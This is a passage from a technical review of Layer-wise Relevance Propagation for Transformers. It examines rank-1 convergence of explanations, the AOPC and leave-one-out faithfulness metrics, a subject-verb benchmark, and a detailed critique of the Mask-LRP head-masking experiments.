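Sixt and colleagues proved that an endless product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1 if the matrices themselves approach a limit. They exclude limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. A rank-1 matrix has the form $c\gamma^{\top}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors, so

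$$Cv=c\,(\gamma^{\top}v).$$

The term in brackets is a single number. Choosing another class changes that number but not the pattern $c$, so normalising the heatmap removes the difference.

A constructed example with two neurons per layer shows why this happens. Suppose each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other neuron in that layer. If the explanation for one class starts with all its relevance on the left neuron, the left and right shares are 0.70 and 0.30 after one layer, 0.58 and 0.42 after two, and 0.502 and 0.498 after six. The explanation for the other class starts on the right neuron and gives the same numbers in reverse. After six layers, the two explanations are almost identical, even though every layer conserved the total relevance.

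Negative shares can preserve the difference. If each neuron passes 150% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and −50% to the other one, the total is still conserved, but six layers turn a starting relevance of 1 into 32.5 and −31.5. The class remains easy to recognise, but the scores become much larger. Sixt and colleagues found that an LRP variant with large positive and negative weights avoided convergence but produced noisy heatmaps.

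### What Sixt and colleagues tested

The experiments used 200 validation images and three image networks, none of which was a Transformer: a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, VGG-16, and ResNet-50, which has residual connections.

One test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. Methods whose matrix products converged scored very close to 1, while the others scored between about 0.4 and 0.8. In one example on VGG-16, the positive-only rule produced nearly the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles Spaniel".

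In another test, the researchers replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors and passed both down the network. If the resulting vectors point in the same direction, the lower layers have erased the difference between them. For the positive-only rule, the median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999 (1 means identical directions), even in the small six-layer network. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, so including some negative contributions is not always enough to prevent convergence.

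The ε-rule without its stabiliser did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, which compares an input with a reference and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues prevented the two signs from mixing in DeepLIFT, it converged too. This is the best evidence that the treatment of signs caused the convergence, because the networks and the rest of the method stayed the same.

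They also replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the top of the network, and found that the converging methods' heatmaps barely changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, dispute what such a test can show. In their experiments, LRP did poorly on this test but clearly outperformed several gradient methods on another, which measures how covering parts of an image affects the prediction.

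They give two reasons for the disagreement. Noise scores well on a test that rewards any change in the heatmap, and randomising a layer may leave much of the model's behaviour intact. In ResNet-34, for example, the logits before and after randomising one late layer were strongly correlated, and the part of the LRP explanation that passed through the residual connection correctly stayed almost the same.

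Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. Their second reason does not explain why two classes should have the same heatmap in an unchanged network. Some similarity is legitimate in such a network, because a lake surface that the lower layers ignore is irrelevant to every class. But for a similarity close to 1, the heatmaps must also match on the relevant parts of the image. Their first reason does weaken the comparison between methods, since noise may account for some of the lower similarity of signed explanations.

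*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another explanation for why such heatmaps barely change when the model's weights are randomized. It argues that the heatmaps represent the input information used in a decision and should not be read as scores for the inputs. If so, a heatmap could show useful information without showing how much each part of the input counted toward a particular class, which is what an LRP token score is meant to measure.

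### How far the result carries over to Transformers

The theorem does not apply to CP-LRP or AttnLRP with the ε-rule, because their matrices contain negative entries. It could apply to a Transformer explained with the positive-only rule throughout, but two features of the architecture may slow the convergence.

The feed-forward parts process each token separately, much like the 1×1 convolutions that Sixt and colleagues discuss, where convergence happens only within each location. In a Transformer, the pattern of relevance inside a token's vector could therefore become the same for all classes while the token's total relevance still differed between classes. The token's score is that total, so it stops depending on the class only if the differences between tokens also disappear, and relevance moves between tokens in the attention layers.

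Residual connections help to preserve those differences. In the two-neuron example, if three quarters of the relevance skips each layer, the split after twelve layers is 57% to 43%, compared with almost exactly 50% to 50% without the residual connection. Residual connections do not always prevent convergence, however, since the positive-only rule also converged in ResNet-50, which has them.

The most direct evidence on a Transformer comes from Chefer and colleagues, who applied the positive-only rule to ViT. In their pixel-removal test, switching from explaining the predicted class to explaining the correct one changed one of the rule's two scores by 0.01 and left the other unchanged, while Transformer attribution improved on both scores. In images with two objects, the positive-only rule also produced similar heatmaps for both objects.

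These results fit the theorem but do not confirm its mechanism in Transformers, because partial LRP was just as insensitive to the class even though it stops at the last block and so passes through only a few layers. Either convergence is very fast, as in the small network of Sixt and colleagues, or something else also removes the class information. For text, Han and colleagues used full LRP on BERT as a baseline, and its token rankings still depended partly on the class.

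## How to tell that a token explanation is wrong

A token explanation is wrong if it ranks tokens the model did not rely on above tokens it did rely on. In the example with three heads, the positive-only rule made this mistake when it ranked [SEP] above "charming". In the variant where the −3 came from "the", the ε-rule's high score for [SEP] was surprising but correct, because it matched [SEP]'s real effect.

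*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. The paper imagines an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the sensible-looking explanations, even though none of the highlights would reflect what the model used. So readers' approval of an explanation, or their success at a task when using it, can't show that the explanation is faithful.

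Whether a model "relied on" a token also depends on how one checks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if its scores predict the effects of a specified set of interventions, such as masking a token, within a stated tolerance. By this definition, an explanation can be faithful for one intervention and unfaithful for another. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model, so any method has counterexamples, and that the useful question is how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

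### Masking the highest-ranked tokens

For AOPC and a related log-odds score, Song and colleagues mask the top $k$ percent of the tokens in each text and compare the probability $f$ of the predicted class before and after. Averaged over $N$ texts, their two measures are

$$\text{AOPC}(k)=\frac1N\sum_{n}\Big(f(x_n)-f(\tilde x_n^{\,k})\Big),\qquad \text{LOdds}(k)=\frac1N\sum_{n}\log\frac{f(\tilde x_n^{\,k})}{f(x_n)},$$

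where $\tilde x_n^{\,k}$ is the masked text. A good explanation has a high AOPC and a strongly negative log-odds score. Despite its name, the log-odds score compares probabilities and not odds.

Other researchers mask the tokens one after another and average the drop in confidence over all the steps. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses this more general form. The following example, with invented confidences, applies it to the first three tokens in two rankings of "it's a charming and often affecting journey".

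| Tokens masked | Ranking A | Confidence | Ranking B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.98 | | 0.98 |
| 1 | "charming" | 0.80 | "a" | 0.97 |
| 2 | "affecting" | 0.45 | "and" | 0.96 |
| 3 | "journey" | 0.40 | "charming" | 0.78 |

The AOPC over three steps is

- ranking A: (0.18 + 0.53 + 0.58) / 3 = 0.43
- ranking B: (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.08

With all three tokens masked, the log-odds scores are ln(0.40 / 0.98) ≈ −0.90 for A and ln(0.78 / 0.98) ≈ −0.23 for B. A does better on both measures.

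AOPC and the log-odds score can disagree when the model's confidence is already low. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 adds only 0.05 to AOPC, but it changes the log-odds score by −0.69, as much as a fall from 0.98 to 0.49 does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) combines the two scores by computing AOPC from log-probabilities.

The number of masked tokens also matters. That work masks one to five tokens in short texts and 1% to 5% of the tokens in long ones, while *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) masks 10% to 50%. In a 200-token review, the first range is 2 to 10 tokens and the second is 20 to 100.

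### Removing the least relevant tokens first

AOPC over the top few tokens gives no information about the rest of the ranking. An explanation could put "charming" first and "affecting" last and still do fairly well. Removal curves, which Chefer and colleagues used for image pixels, test the whole order by deleting tokens from both ends of the ranking. For a text with $T$ tokens, the average heights of the two curves are

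$$\text{MoRF}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}f(x_{\setminus\text{top }i}),\qquad \text{LeRF}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}f(x_{\setminus\text{bottom }i}).$$

MoRF ("most relevant first") should be low, and LeRF ("least relevant first") should be high. You et al. summarise an explanation as LeRF − MoRF. In the example, an explanation that ranked "affecting" last would lower LeRF from the first deletion on.

### What else changes an AOPC score

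Even a perfect explanation can receive a mediocre AOPC. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that have four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4 .$$

The true contributions are the weights. Removing the inputs in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$. The scores differ only because $f_1$ spreads its decision over more inputs.

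The researchers found the same problem in trained language models. On one dataset, the highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. They propose to rescale the score between the lowest and the highest value possible for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}} .$$

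Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the tokens, which is 362,880 orders for the nine words and punctuation marks of the "charming" sentence. For longer texts, the search keeps only the most promising orders at each step.

For a given text and model, the limits are the same for every explanation method, so rescaling cannot change which method scores best. Comparing raw scores from different studies is riskier. For example, AttCAT has an AOPC of 0.461 on SST-2 in the tests by Han and colleagues but 0.405 in those by Song and colleagues, although both tested it on a BERT classifier.

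A more basic objection is that masked text differs from the text the classifier was trained on. Once "charming", "affecting" and "journey" are masked in the review, confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the input is unusual, and AOPC does not distinguish between these causes. The choice of replacement also affects the result. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues use its end-of-sequence token instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing methods only under identical replacements.

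*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) includes a softer version of the test, which deletes random entries of a token's vector instead of the whole token. If a token has an importance of 0.8, each entry is set to zero with a probability of 80%. This makes the change less abrupt, but a vector with mostly zero entries is also unlike those the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is stricter and counts only the kinds of interventions used during training. That works for models trained on masked text, but it does not help with an existing classifier trained without it.

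An LRP explanation can also get a low AOPC because LRP usually explains a logit, while AOPC measures a probability. A word like "film" in the earlier example, which raises both class logits equally, can correctly receive a high LRP score and still lower the AOPC.

### Correlation with leave-one-out

AOPC uses only the order of the tokens. Comparing an explanation with leave-one-out also tests the sizes and signs of the scores. The leave-one-out score of token $i$ is

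$$L_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

and the agreement with the relevance scores $R_i$ is usually the Pearson correlation,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(L_i-\bar L)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (L_i-\bar L)^2}} ,$$

where the bars mark averages over the tokens. You and colleagues remove a token by preventing the heads from attending to it, record the change in the predicted logit, and average $r$ over all texts. They acknowledge that this kind of removal may also produce inputs unlike the training data.

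Leave-one-out misses evidence that the text contains twice. Two more toy models from Edin and colleagues make this easy to see:

$$f_3=0.7\,(x_1\text{ or }x_2)+0.3\,(x_3\text{ or }x_4),\qquad f_4=0.7\,(x_1\text{ and }x_2)+0.3\,(x_3\text{ and }x_4).$$

With all inputs equal to 1, both models output 1. Removing any single input from $f_3$ does not change its output, so all four leave-one-out scores are zero, even though the inputs together produce the whole output. For $f_4$ the scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 2, because each input receives full credit for a contribution that it shares with another.

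An explanation that divides the relevance among redundant words can therefore correlate poorly with leave-one-out while naming exactly the right words.

Results from You and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They also ranked tokens for removal curves by their leave-one-out scores. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, LeRF − MoRF was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. On the shorter reviews of SST, the three were close, at 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79. Long reviews probably repeat their opinion more often, so removing one word at a time reveals less about them.

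Which LRP variant looks better can depend on the test. On SST, AttnLRP had the larger gap between the removal curves, while CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out.

### Contrastive targets

For a language model, the two "classes" are usually two possible next words, and most of the evidence for one is also evidence for the other. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The word "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", so it supports "barking", "crying" and "walking" alike. Ordinary explanations such as gradient times input usually give the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from".

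A contrastive target asks why the model preferred one word to another. As in the "film" example, the explanation starts from a difference of logits, here $f_p$ for the predicted word minus $f_o$ for the alternative. For LRP in its modified-gradient form,

$$R_i(f_p-f_o)=x_i\,\frac{\partial (f_p-f_o)}{\partial x_i}=R_i(f_p)-R_i(f_o).$$

If "from" supports "barking" and "crying" equally, its score is zero, while the score for "dog" is the amount by which it supports "barking" more than "crying". This does not hold for GAE, because it sets negative values to zero before combining heads and layers.

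The model may still have used "from" despite its score of zero, since without it the model might not have chosen a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive explanation addresses a narrower question, which is easier to test. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applies this idea to speech translation, separating why a model chose the feminine "curiosa" over the masculine "curioso" from why it produced a word for "curious".

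Yin and Neubig compared ordinary and contrastive versions of three explanation methods on 12 kinds of grammatical contrast. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". The contrastive versions generally agreed better with such evidence, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. None of the three methods was LRP, so the experiment supports using a contrastive target but not any particular propagation rule.

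### Testing against the grammatical subject

The correct explanation is also known in the singular-or-plural verb task that Abnar and Zuidema used, because the verb's form depends on its subject. For "the key to the cabinets", an explanation should point to "key". Arras and colleagues used this task to build a benchmark of about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. The contrastive target is the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form.

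The sentences came from an existing dataset in which each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, such as "cabinets", so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would fail. An automatic parser identified the subjects. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 received only the part before the verb. The models chose the correct verb form in 92% to 97% of the sentences, and the researchers evaluated explanations only for these correct predictions.

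The main measure here is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

$$\text{MRR}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_n},$$

where $\text{rank}_n$ is the position of the subject when the explanation for sentence $n$ sorts the tokens by relevance. If the subject comes first, second and fourth in three sentences, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.58.

Arras and colleagues also tested ALTI-Logit, an extension of ALTI that splits the logit among the outputs of the blocks and traces only the attention parts back to the tokens. They did not adapt it to BERT.

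| MRR of the subject | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Plain gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | – | 0.718 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | 0.521 | 0.580 | – | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| GPT2-small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.326 |

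AttnLRP finds the subject better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama, but CP-LRP does better on GPT-2. The pattern holds for both the small and the large model of each family, so chance is an unlikely cause. Arras and colleagues write that they are "not yet able to understand why". Neither reading direction nor the position of normalisation explains the difference on its own, because GPT-2 and Llama both process text from left to right and normalise before the heads, yet different rules work better on them.

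*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) also found no rule that suited every model. It used a faithfulness test to choose the LRP rules for each architecture, and the test selected AttnLRP for models based on Pythia and scGPT but not for one based on Gemma 2. But the choice does not always matter. In another of the paper's models, replacing AttnLRP with the attention rule of Ali and colleagues left the rankings almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946.

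The scores in different rows of the table are not directly comparable because the subject competes with more tokens in BERT's inputs. These inputs have 30 tokens on average, compared with only 11 for the other models, mainly because they also include the text after the verb.

How the methods compare also depends on the measure. On GPT2-small, ALTI-Logit has the best MRR, but CP-LRP places a larger share of its positive relevance on the subject, 36.7% compared with 34.2%. Another measure counts the subject as correct if its relevance is positive, and any other token as correct if its relevance is zero or negative. Random scores reach 0.500 on this measure for BERT-base, while CP-LRP reaches only 0.339. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is wrong to assume that only the subject should have positive relevance, since another word can reasonably give the right verb form a little support.

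### Whether the subject is the right answer

Wrong labels can distort the scores on a benchmark of this kind. In an earlier version by other researchers, the expected answer was the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT2-small with those labels and 0.81 after Arras and colleagues corrected them.

Even if the model chooses the correct verb form, it may not have used the subject. In "these keys to the cabinet", the word "these" also shows that the subject is plural. BERT can also use words after the verb, such as "their" in "are on their hooks". Two thirds of the verbs in the benchmark are plural, so a model with a general preference for plural forms would often be right without relying much on the subject. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness because the labels reflect what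 a model should do rather than what it does.

Heatmaps from Arras and colleagues show how hard it can be to call an explanation wrong. They cover the five sentences for which Llama-3.2-1B most strongly preferred the correct verb form. AttnLRP concentrated its relevance on the subject. ALTI-Logit also highlighted the subject but gave high relevance to the special token that marks the beginning of the text, which lowers its score on the benchmark.

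The first token cannot hold information about the subject, because Llama processes text from left to right and computes the same vectors for that token in every sentence. But it is the usual attention sink, and its value vector could still favour one verb form by a fixed amount whenever a head attends to it. Removing its contribution and measuring the change in the logit difference would show whether its high score was an error.

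The five sentences are also easy because the subject comes directly before the verb, with no misleading noun in between. The dataset was supposed to guarantee such a noun, but the original annotation and the new parser apparently disagreed about some subjects.

Changing only "key" to "keys" would test whether the model responds to the subject, but not whether the subject matters more than every other word. Another approach is to control what the model can learn. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a setting in which neither particular words nor particular positions should indicate the class, so a method that keeps favouring certain words or positions is itself biased. However, the model performs poorly in this setting, and the researchers expected faithfulness to be hard to measure when the model relies on no specific signal.

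## The head-masking experiments

The claim that irrelevant attention distorts LRP's explanations rests mainly on experiments that Song and colleagues published in the Findings of EACL 2024. Their method, Mask-LRP, drops the relevance of every attention head that does not track grammar or position, but leaves the classifier unchanged. If those heads distort the explanation, dropping their relevance should improve the token ranking.

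### Which heads the mask keeps

Song and colleagues count how often a head's largest attention weight falls on a word in one of four grammatical relations: subject, direct object, adjectival modifier and adverbial modifier. In "The car is red", for example, a head's attention from "red" to "car" counts towards the subject relation.

Some hits are accidental. Adjectives usually stand just before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the previous token will often find the adjective without tracking grammar. The test therefore requires a head to beat the relation's most common position by a margin of 0.1:

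$$M_{\text{synt}}^{(l,h)}=\sum_{k}\mathbb 1\Big\{\alpha_k^{(l,h)}>\max_i\lambda_k^i+0.1\Big\}.$$

Here $\alpha_k^{(l,h)}$ is the hit rate of head $h$ in block $l$ for relation $k$, and $\lambda_k^i$ is the share of cases in which the related word is at relative position $i$. The indicator $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The best subject head in Voita and colleagues' subtitle model would pass this test easily, while the one in their WMT model would be right at the threshold.

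The second test looks for heads whose largest weight falls on one fixed relative position, such as the next token, more than 80% of the time:

$$M_{\text{pos}}^{(l,h)}=\sum_{i}\mathbb 1\Big\{\alpha_i^{(l,h)}>0.8\Big\}.$$

The head mask is the sum of the two tables. Song and colleagues describe its entries as zeros and ones, but under the formula a head that passes for two relations would get a 2.

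Every head that fails both tests counts as irrelevant, including many that attend to various relative positions. A head that always attends to [SEP] also fails, because the distance to [SEP] differs from token to token. The mask therefore removes most attention sinks and any head that tracks rare words, sentiment or a grammatical relation other than the four tested. Song and colleagues left out other relations, such as the one for "it" as a dummy subject, partly because using them in explanations could confuse people, which is a reason to expect more readable explanations but not more faithful ones.

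The labels also rely on parts of the attention maps that may not affect the prediction. In the last block, only the attention from [CLS] can change the logit. A head there is labeled syntactic because of how it connects words to each other, which is irrelevant to the logit. The label does not directly describe what [CLS] attends to, since [CLS] is not a word and has no subject or modifier. This matters because Song and colleagues found that syntactic heads tend to gather in the later blocks and positional heads in the earlier ones.

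### What happens to the discarded relevance

Mask-LRP propagates relevance backwards from the target class using the positive-only rule. In each block, it multiplies each head's relevance by that head's entry in the mask. This removes relevance, so Song and colleagues rescale the remainder to match the total that entered the block. If a block's heads held 10 units of relevance and the kept heads held 4 of them, rescaling multiplies those 4 units by 2.5. The tokens that the kept heads attended to therefore also receive the 6 units from the discarded heads.

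The printed formula does not quite do this. For the syntactic heads it is

$$R_{\text{synt}}\leftarrow R_{\text{synt}}\cdot\frac{\left|\sum R_{\text{synt}}\right|}{\left|\sum R\right|}\cdot\frac{\sum R_{\text{synt}}^{\text{in}}}{\sum R_{\text{synt}}},$$

where "in" marks the relevance before the step, and the positional heads have a matching formula. Suppose the syntactic heads hold 3 units before and after the step and the positional heads hold 1. The formula leaves ¾ × 3 = 2.25 and ¼ × 1 = 0.25, which add up to 2.5 instead of 4. With the total incoming relevance of 4 in the last numerator, the result would be 3 and 1, as intended. That version would also match the normalisation in Transformer attribution, so the difference is probably a misprint.

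The last step combines the blocks with the Transformer attribution formula, using only the relevance of the kept heads. A block with no kept heads contributes the identity matrix $I$ and passes the scores on unchanged. Mask-LRP takes the token scores from the product of the blocks' matrices and never carries relevance all the way to the input vectors, so it differs from ordinary LRP by more than the removal of some heads.

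### The results on five datasets

Song and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base classifiers that others had fine-tuned and published. Three of the tasks were sentiment classification, on SST-2, IMDB and Yelp. The other two were MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP, where it judges whether two questions are duplicates. For QQP they used only pairs labelled as duplicates, since deleting words from two different questions leaves them different. The evaluation sets ranged from 872 reviews for SST-2 to 38,000 for Yelp.

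The table gives the AOPC for plain LRP, GAE, a random mask that keeps as many heads as the chosen one, and the chosen mask. The last column shows how much of the chosen mask's improvement over GAE the random mask also achieves.

| Dataset | Plain LRP | GAE | Random mask | Chosen mask | Random mask's share of the gain over GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.336 | 0.423 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 60% |
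| IMDB | 0.288 | 0.384 | 0.387 | 0.392 | 38% |
| Yelp | 0.163 | 0.404 | 0.426 | 0.434 | 73% |
| MNLI | 0.131 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.148 | none |
| QQP | 0.438 | 0.447 | 0.448 | 0.451 | 25% |

The chosen mask has the highest AOPC on every dataset, ahead of raw attention, rollout, partial LRP, AttCAT and two gradient methods from image recognition. It leads ALTI by 0.050 to 0.071 on the three sentiment datasets where Song and colleagues tested ALTI. It also has the best log-odds score on every dataset except Yelp, where AttCAT reaches −2.034 and Mask-LRP −1.898.

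Song and colleagues used attention statistics to choose which heads to mask. This supports their result, because testing the mask on AOPC would be circular if they had tuned it to maximise AOPC.

The gains are small, however. The abstract reports an improvement of "over 3% to 33%", and the lower figure fits SST-2, where Mask-LRP's AOPC is 3.5% above that of GAE. Calculated the same way, its lead over the best competing method is 2.1% on IMDB, 2.8% on MNLI and 0.2% on QQP. The methods hardly differ on QQP, where all ten rows of the results lie between 0.437 and 0.451.

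Masking also accounts for only a small part of the difference between plain LRP and Mask-LRP. On SST-2 the difference is 0.102. Moving from plain LRP to GAE, which uses every head, accounts for 0.087 of it. Dropping heads at random adds 0.009, and choosing them by function adds the last 0.006. On Yelp the three steps add 0.241, 0.022 and 0.008.

Plain LRP is a weak baseline. It scored below rollout on four of the five datasets, although rollout ignores both the values and the class. Song and colleagues describe LRP with the positive-only rule, so the baseline probably used that rule too. They cite Ali and colleagues' 2022 work but don't compare against CP-LRP, and AttnLRP only came out the same year as their paper. The results therefore don't show that masking improves on an LRP variant designed for Transformers.

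Song and colleagues masked heads only inside the gradient-weighted product, so the effect of the masked heads on LRP itself remains unmeasured. A more direct test of the claim would use one fixed LRP rule to propagate relevance to the input tokens, once with all heads and once without the unlabelled ones.

### What the random mask shows

Song and colleagues cite the random mask's lead over GAE as evidence for their view, arguing that even a random mask reduces attention to irrelevant information. But the heads are masked at random, regardless of their function. On average, the mask drops the same fraction of the syntactic and positional heads as of the others, so the proportion of irrelevant information among the remaining heads stays the same. If the mask still helps, using fewer heads may be an advantage in itself.

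The product of maps offers a possible reason. Suppose a mask shrinks the attention term of both blocks in a two-block model by a factor $s$. With $B_1$ and $B_2$ as the attention terms,

$$(I+sB_2)(I+sB_1)=I+s(B_1+B_2)+s^2B_2B_1 .$$

If $s$ is one half, routes through one head lose half their score and routes through two heads lose three quarters. This can change the ranking of the tokens even if no particular head is responsible. The rescaling in Mask-LRP counteracts this, but it restores only the total relevance of a block, not the product of relevance and gradient. Keeping all the heads and multiplying their maps by a constant could test for the effect.

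Another possible reason is that Mask-LRP differs from the GAE baseline in more than the mask. GAE multiplies gradients by attention weights, while Mask-LRP multiplies them by relevance, so part of the 0.009 difference on SST-2 may come from using relevance. The natural control is Transformer attribution with no heads masked, but Song and colleagues do not list it among their baselines.

The comparison between the two masks is better controlled, because both use the same formula and the same number of heads. The chosen mask beats the average random mask on all five datasets. If it were no better than a typical random mask, it would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing so. The difference is clearest on MNLI, where the random mask scores slightly below GAE and the chosen mask scores above it. The labels therefore seem to help select somewhat better heads.

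That advantage is 0.003 to 0.008 in AOPC. Song and colleagues report an AOPC of 0.432 ± 0.005 for the random masks on SST-2. If 0.005 is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one random mask in nine would do as well as the chosen one. The SST-2 log-odds scores are almost equal, at −1.205 ± 0.004 for the random masks and −1.208 for the chosen mask. Chance is a less likely explanation on MNLI and QQP, where the chosen mask's AOPC is about three standard deviations above the random average.

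### Restoring the masked heads

In a further experiment on SST-2, Song and colleagues started from the chosen mask and restored between 10% and 100% of the discarded heads, selected at random, by changing their mask values from zero to one. The explanations became worse as more heads were restored, until the scores reached the level of GAE. They conclude that irrelevant information interferes with LRP in every layer.

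The decline is evidence that the formula works better without these heads. It does not show that their irrelevance is the reason, because restoring randomly masked heads would also lower the score. On SST-2, the score would fall from 0.432 with the random mask to about 0.423 with all heads restored. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how the two curves decline, or removing the same number of syntactic and positional heads to see whether that lowers the scores more.

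Song and colleagues write that their method "degenerates to GAE" at the end of the curve, where the mask is all ones. But by their formula it becomes Transformer attribution, because the formula still uses relevance where Chefer and colleagues use attention weights in GAE.

GAE and Transformer attribution scored almost the same in the 2020 and 2021 image tests, so the curve could end near GAE's score even if the code computed Transformer attribution. If Song and colleagues measured the last point with their own formula, it supplies the control missing from the table, and the random mask's gain comes from using fewer heads. If they instead entered GAE's score because they considered the methods identical, the control is still missing. The code that produced the curve would show which they did.

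### Using only one kind of head

Song and colleagues also tried each half of the mask separately.

| Heads kept | SST-2: AOPC | SST-2: log-odds | QQP: AOPC | QQP: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic and positional | 0.438 | −1.208 | 0.451 | −6.001 |
| Syntactic only | 0.438 | −1.208 | 0.450 | −6.001 |
| Positional only | 0.437 | −1.205 | 0.449 | −5.998 |

Removing either kind of head barely changes AOPC. Song and colleagues suggest that one kind is enough to rank the tokens and that the other adds detail to the scores. AOPC uses only the ranking, so it could not detect such detail.

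By the paper's definition, the syntactic heads carry important information, but dropping all of them lowers AOPC on SST-2 by only 0.001. If important heads can be dropped with so little effect, a mask's success does not show that the heads it drops were unimportant, which weakens the argument about irrelevance.

Most of the attention left in the product comes from the earlier blocks when only positional heads are kept, and from the later blocks when only syntactic heads are kept. The two versions therefore give quite different accounts of how a word's influence reaches [CLS], yet they identify similar tokens as influential. On short reviews, many routes through the product of maps may lead to words like "charming", which would explain why the choice of heads makes little difference.

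On IMDB and Yelp, whose texts are longer, very few heads passed the tests. Song and colleagues infer that the important flow of information in a binary classification task can be remarkably simple. Supporting that inference would require an experiment on the model, because a few heads can be enough to rank the tokens even if the classifier depends on many others to compute its answer. They kept the classifier fixed and never disabled a head in it, so they did not measure how much it needs the heads they call irrelevant.

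### Question answering and the "charming" review

The 33% in the abstract comes from question answering on the two versions of SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. The models were BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and GPT-2. Each model predicts where the answer starts and ends in the passage, and Song and colleagues applied the explanation methods to these two predictions. Their measure, Precision@20, compares the 20 highest-scoring tokens with the tokens of the answer. Mask-LRP beat the three baselines in the table by up to 33.02%.

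Neither LRP nor GAE is among those baselines, so the experiment cannot show whether masking improved the explanation. A version without the mask might have done just as well.

Precision@20 also does not measure faithfulness, because it credits an explanation only for highlighting tokens in the answer. If the question is "When did the climbers reach the summit?" and the passage contains three dates, the model has to use the words "climbers" and "summit" to choose the right date, but an explanation that highlights them gets no credit. The relevance formula also favours the answer automatically, because when it explains the start of the answer, the identity matrix gives the token at that position a score for itself in every block. This built-in score is more prominent when the attention term is weaker, so masking heads could raise Precision@20 without revealing anything new about the model.

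Song and colleagues also compare heatmaps for "it's a charming and often affecting journey". LRP and GAE give little relevance to "journey", while Mask-LRP gives it a higher score. They count this as a success because "journey" is linked to "charming" in the sentence. That link is grammatical, so a mask that keeps grammatical heads can be expected to highlight it. The heatmaps don't show whether the classifier used "journey". Masking the word and recording the change in the logit could begin to test that.

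### Hiding heads that the model used

The objection in principle to Mask-LRP is that it leaves out heads the classifier used to compute its answer. If an unlabelled head raised the logit for "positive", its contribution is part of the reason for the prediction. An explanation that omits it may look neater but be less faithful. Rescaling makes this worse, because it credits the omitted contribution to tokens that the kept heads attended to.

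The three-head example from earlier shows how a mask can go wrong. Head 1 contributed +2 from "charming", head 2 contributed +3 from [SEP], and head 3 contributed −3 from [SEP], for a logit of 2. The next table shows the result of applying different masks to these signed contributions and then rescaling them to a total of 2.

| Heads kept | "charming" before rescaling | [SEP] before rescaling | "charming" after rescaling | [SEP] after rescaling |
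|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | −3 | −4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

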